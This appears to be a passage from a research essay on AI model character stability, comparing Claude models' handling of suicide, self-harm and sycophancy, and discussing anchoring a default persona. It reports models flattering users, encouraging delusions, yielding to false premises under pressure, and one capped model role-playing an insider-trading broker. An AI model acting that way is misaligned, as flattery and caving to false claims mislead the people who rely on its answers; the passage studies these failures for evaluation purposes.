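Anthropic tests both prevention and recovery in its work on users' wellbeing. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic also has models take over real conversations that have already become concerning. In these, Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately 73% of the time and Opus 4.1 36% of the time.

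The gap between prevention and recovery is wider for sycophancy. In automated audits, the 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But when Opus 4.5 took over real conversations in a test of sycophancy, it corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time. The audits and the real conversations differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that developers should measure recovery separately from prevention.

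In a study of personal guidance, Anthropic also reports training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on new guidance data. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it improved in other areas too. Anthropic made this measurement itself, and Opus 4.7 may differ from Opus 4.6 in more than this data.

Independent tests of later models are less reassuring, though they measure other behaviour. In SPINE, Claude Sonnet 5 still gave in to most false premises under sustained pressure, and Claude Opus 5's manner changed markedly after coding sessions.

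Training can also replace one pattern with another. The later Claude models in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* no longer reached the bliss ending but developed other endings, though it isn't clear that Anthropic was trying to remove it. A model that lacks one pattern may still have other attractors in long conversations.

### Making the default character the stable state

Developers could try to make the default character the attractor instead of removing unwanted states one by one. Lu and colleagues argue that post-training currently ties models to this character only loosely. With a stronger tie, a model would return to the character once the user stopped pushing, even with its out-of-character replies still in the context.

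A model's default character can be stable and still be bad. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered users by default, so strengthening its pull towards that default would have preserved the problem. Developers need to get the character right before they make it harder to change.

Tying a model too strongly to even a good character might have drawbacks. Novelists and grieving users also draw models away from the assistant end of the axis, so a cap affects them as well as people seeking harmful advice. Researchers who want a model to play a student or patient already struggle to keep it from returning to its default style.

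The evidence from capping is mixed. The capped Qwen would still play a broker in insider information, but it refused unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Its emotional intelligence scores also held up, which is some evidence that it stayed warm. None of the four benchmarks tested fiction or a long-running character, so they could have missed a loss of range.

A model also needs to revise its answers when a user is right, and strong anchoring could make it resist valid corrections, as some measures against sycophancy do. Ideally, training would stabilise the model's values and judgement while leaving its factual beliefs and tone open to change. Researchers could test this by giving the same model valid and invalid objections, and harmless and harmful role-play requests, and counting both unwarranted resistance and unwarranted compliance as failures.
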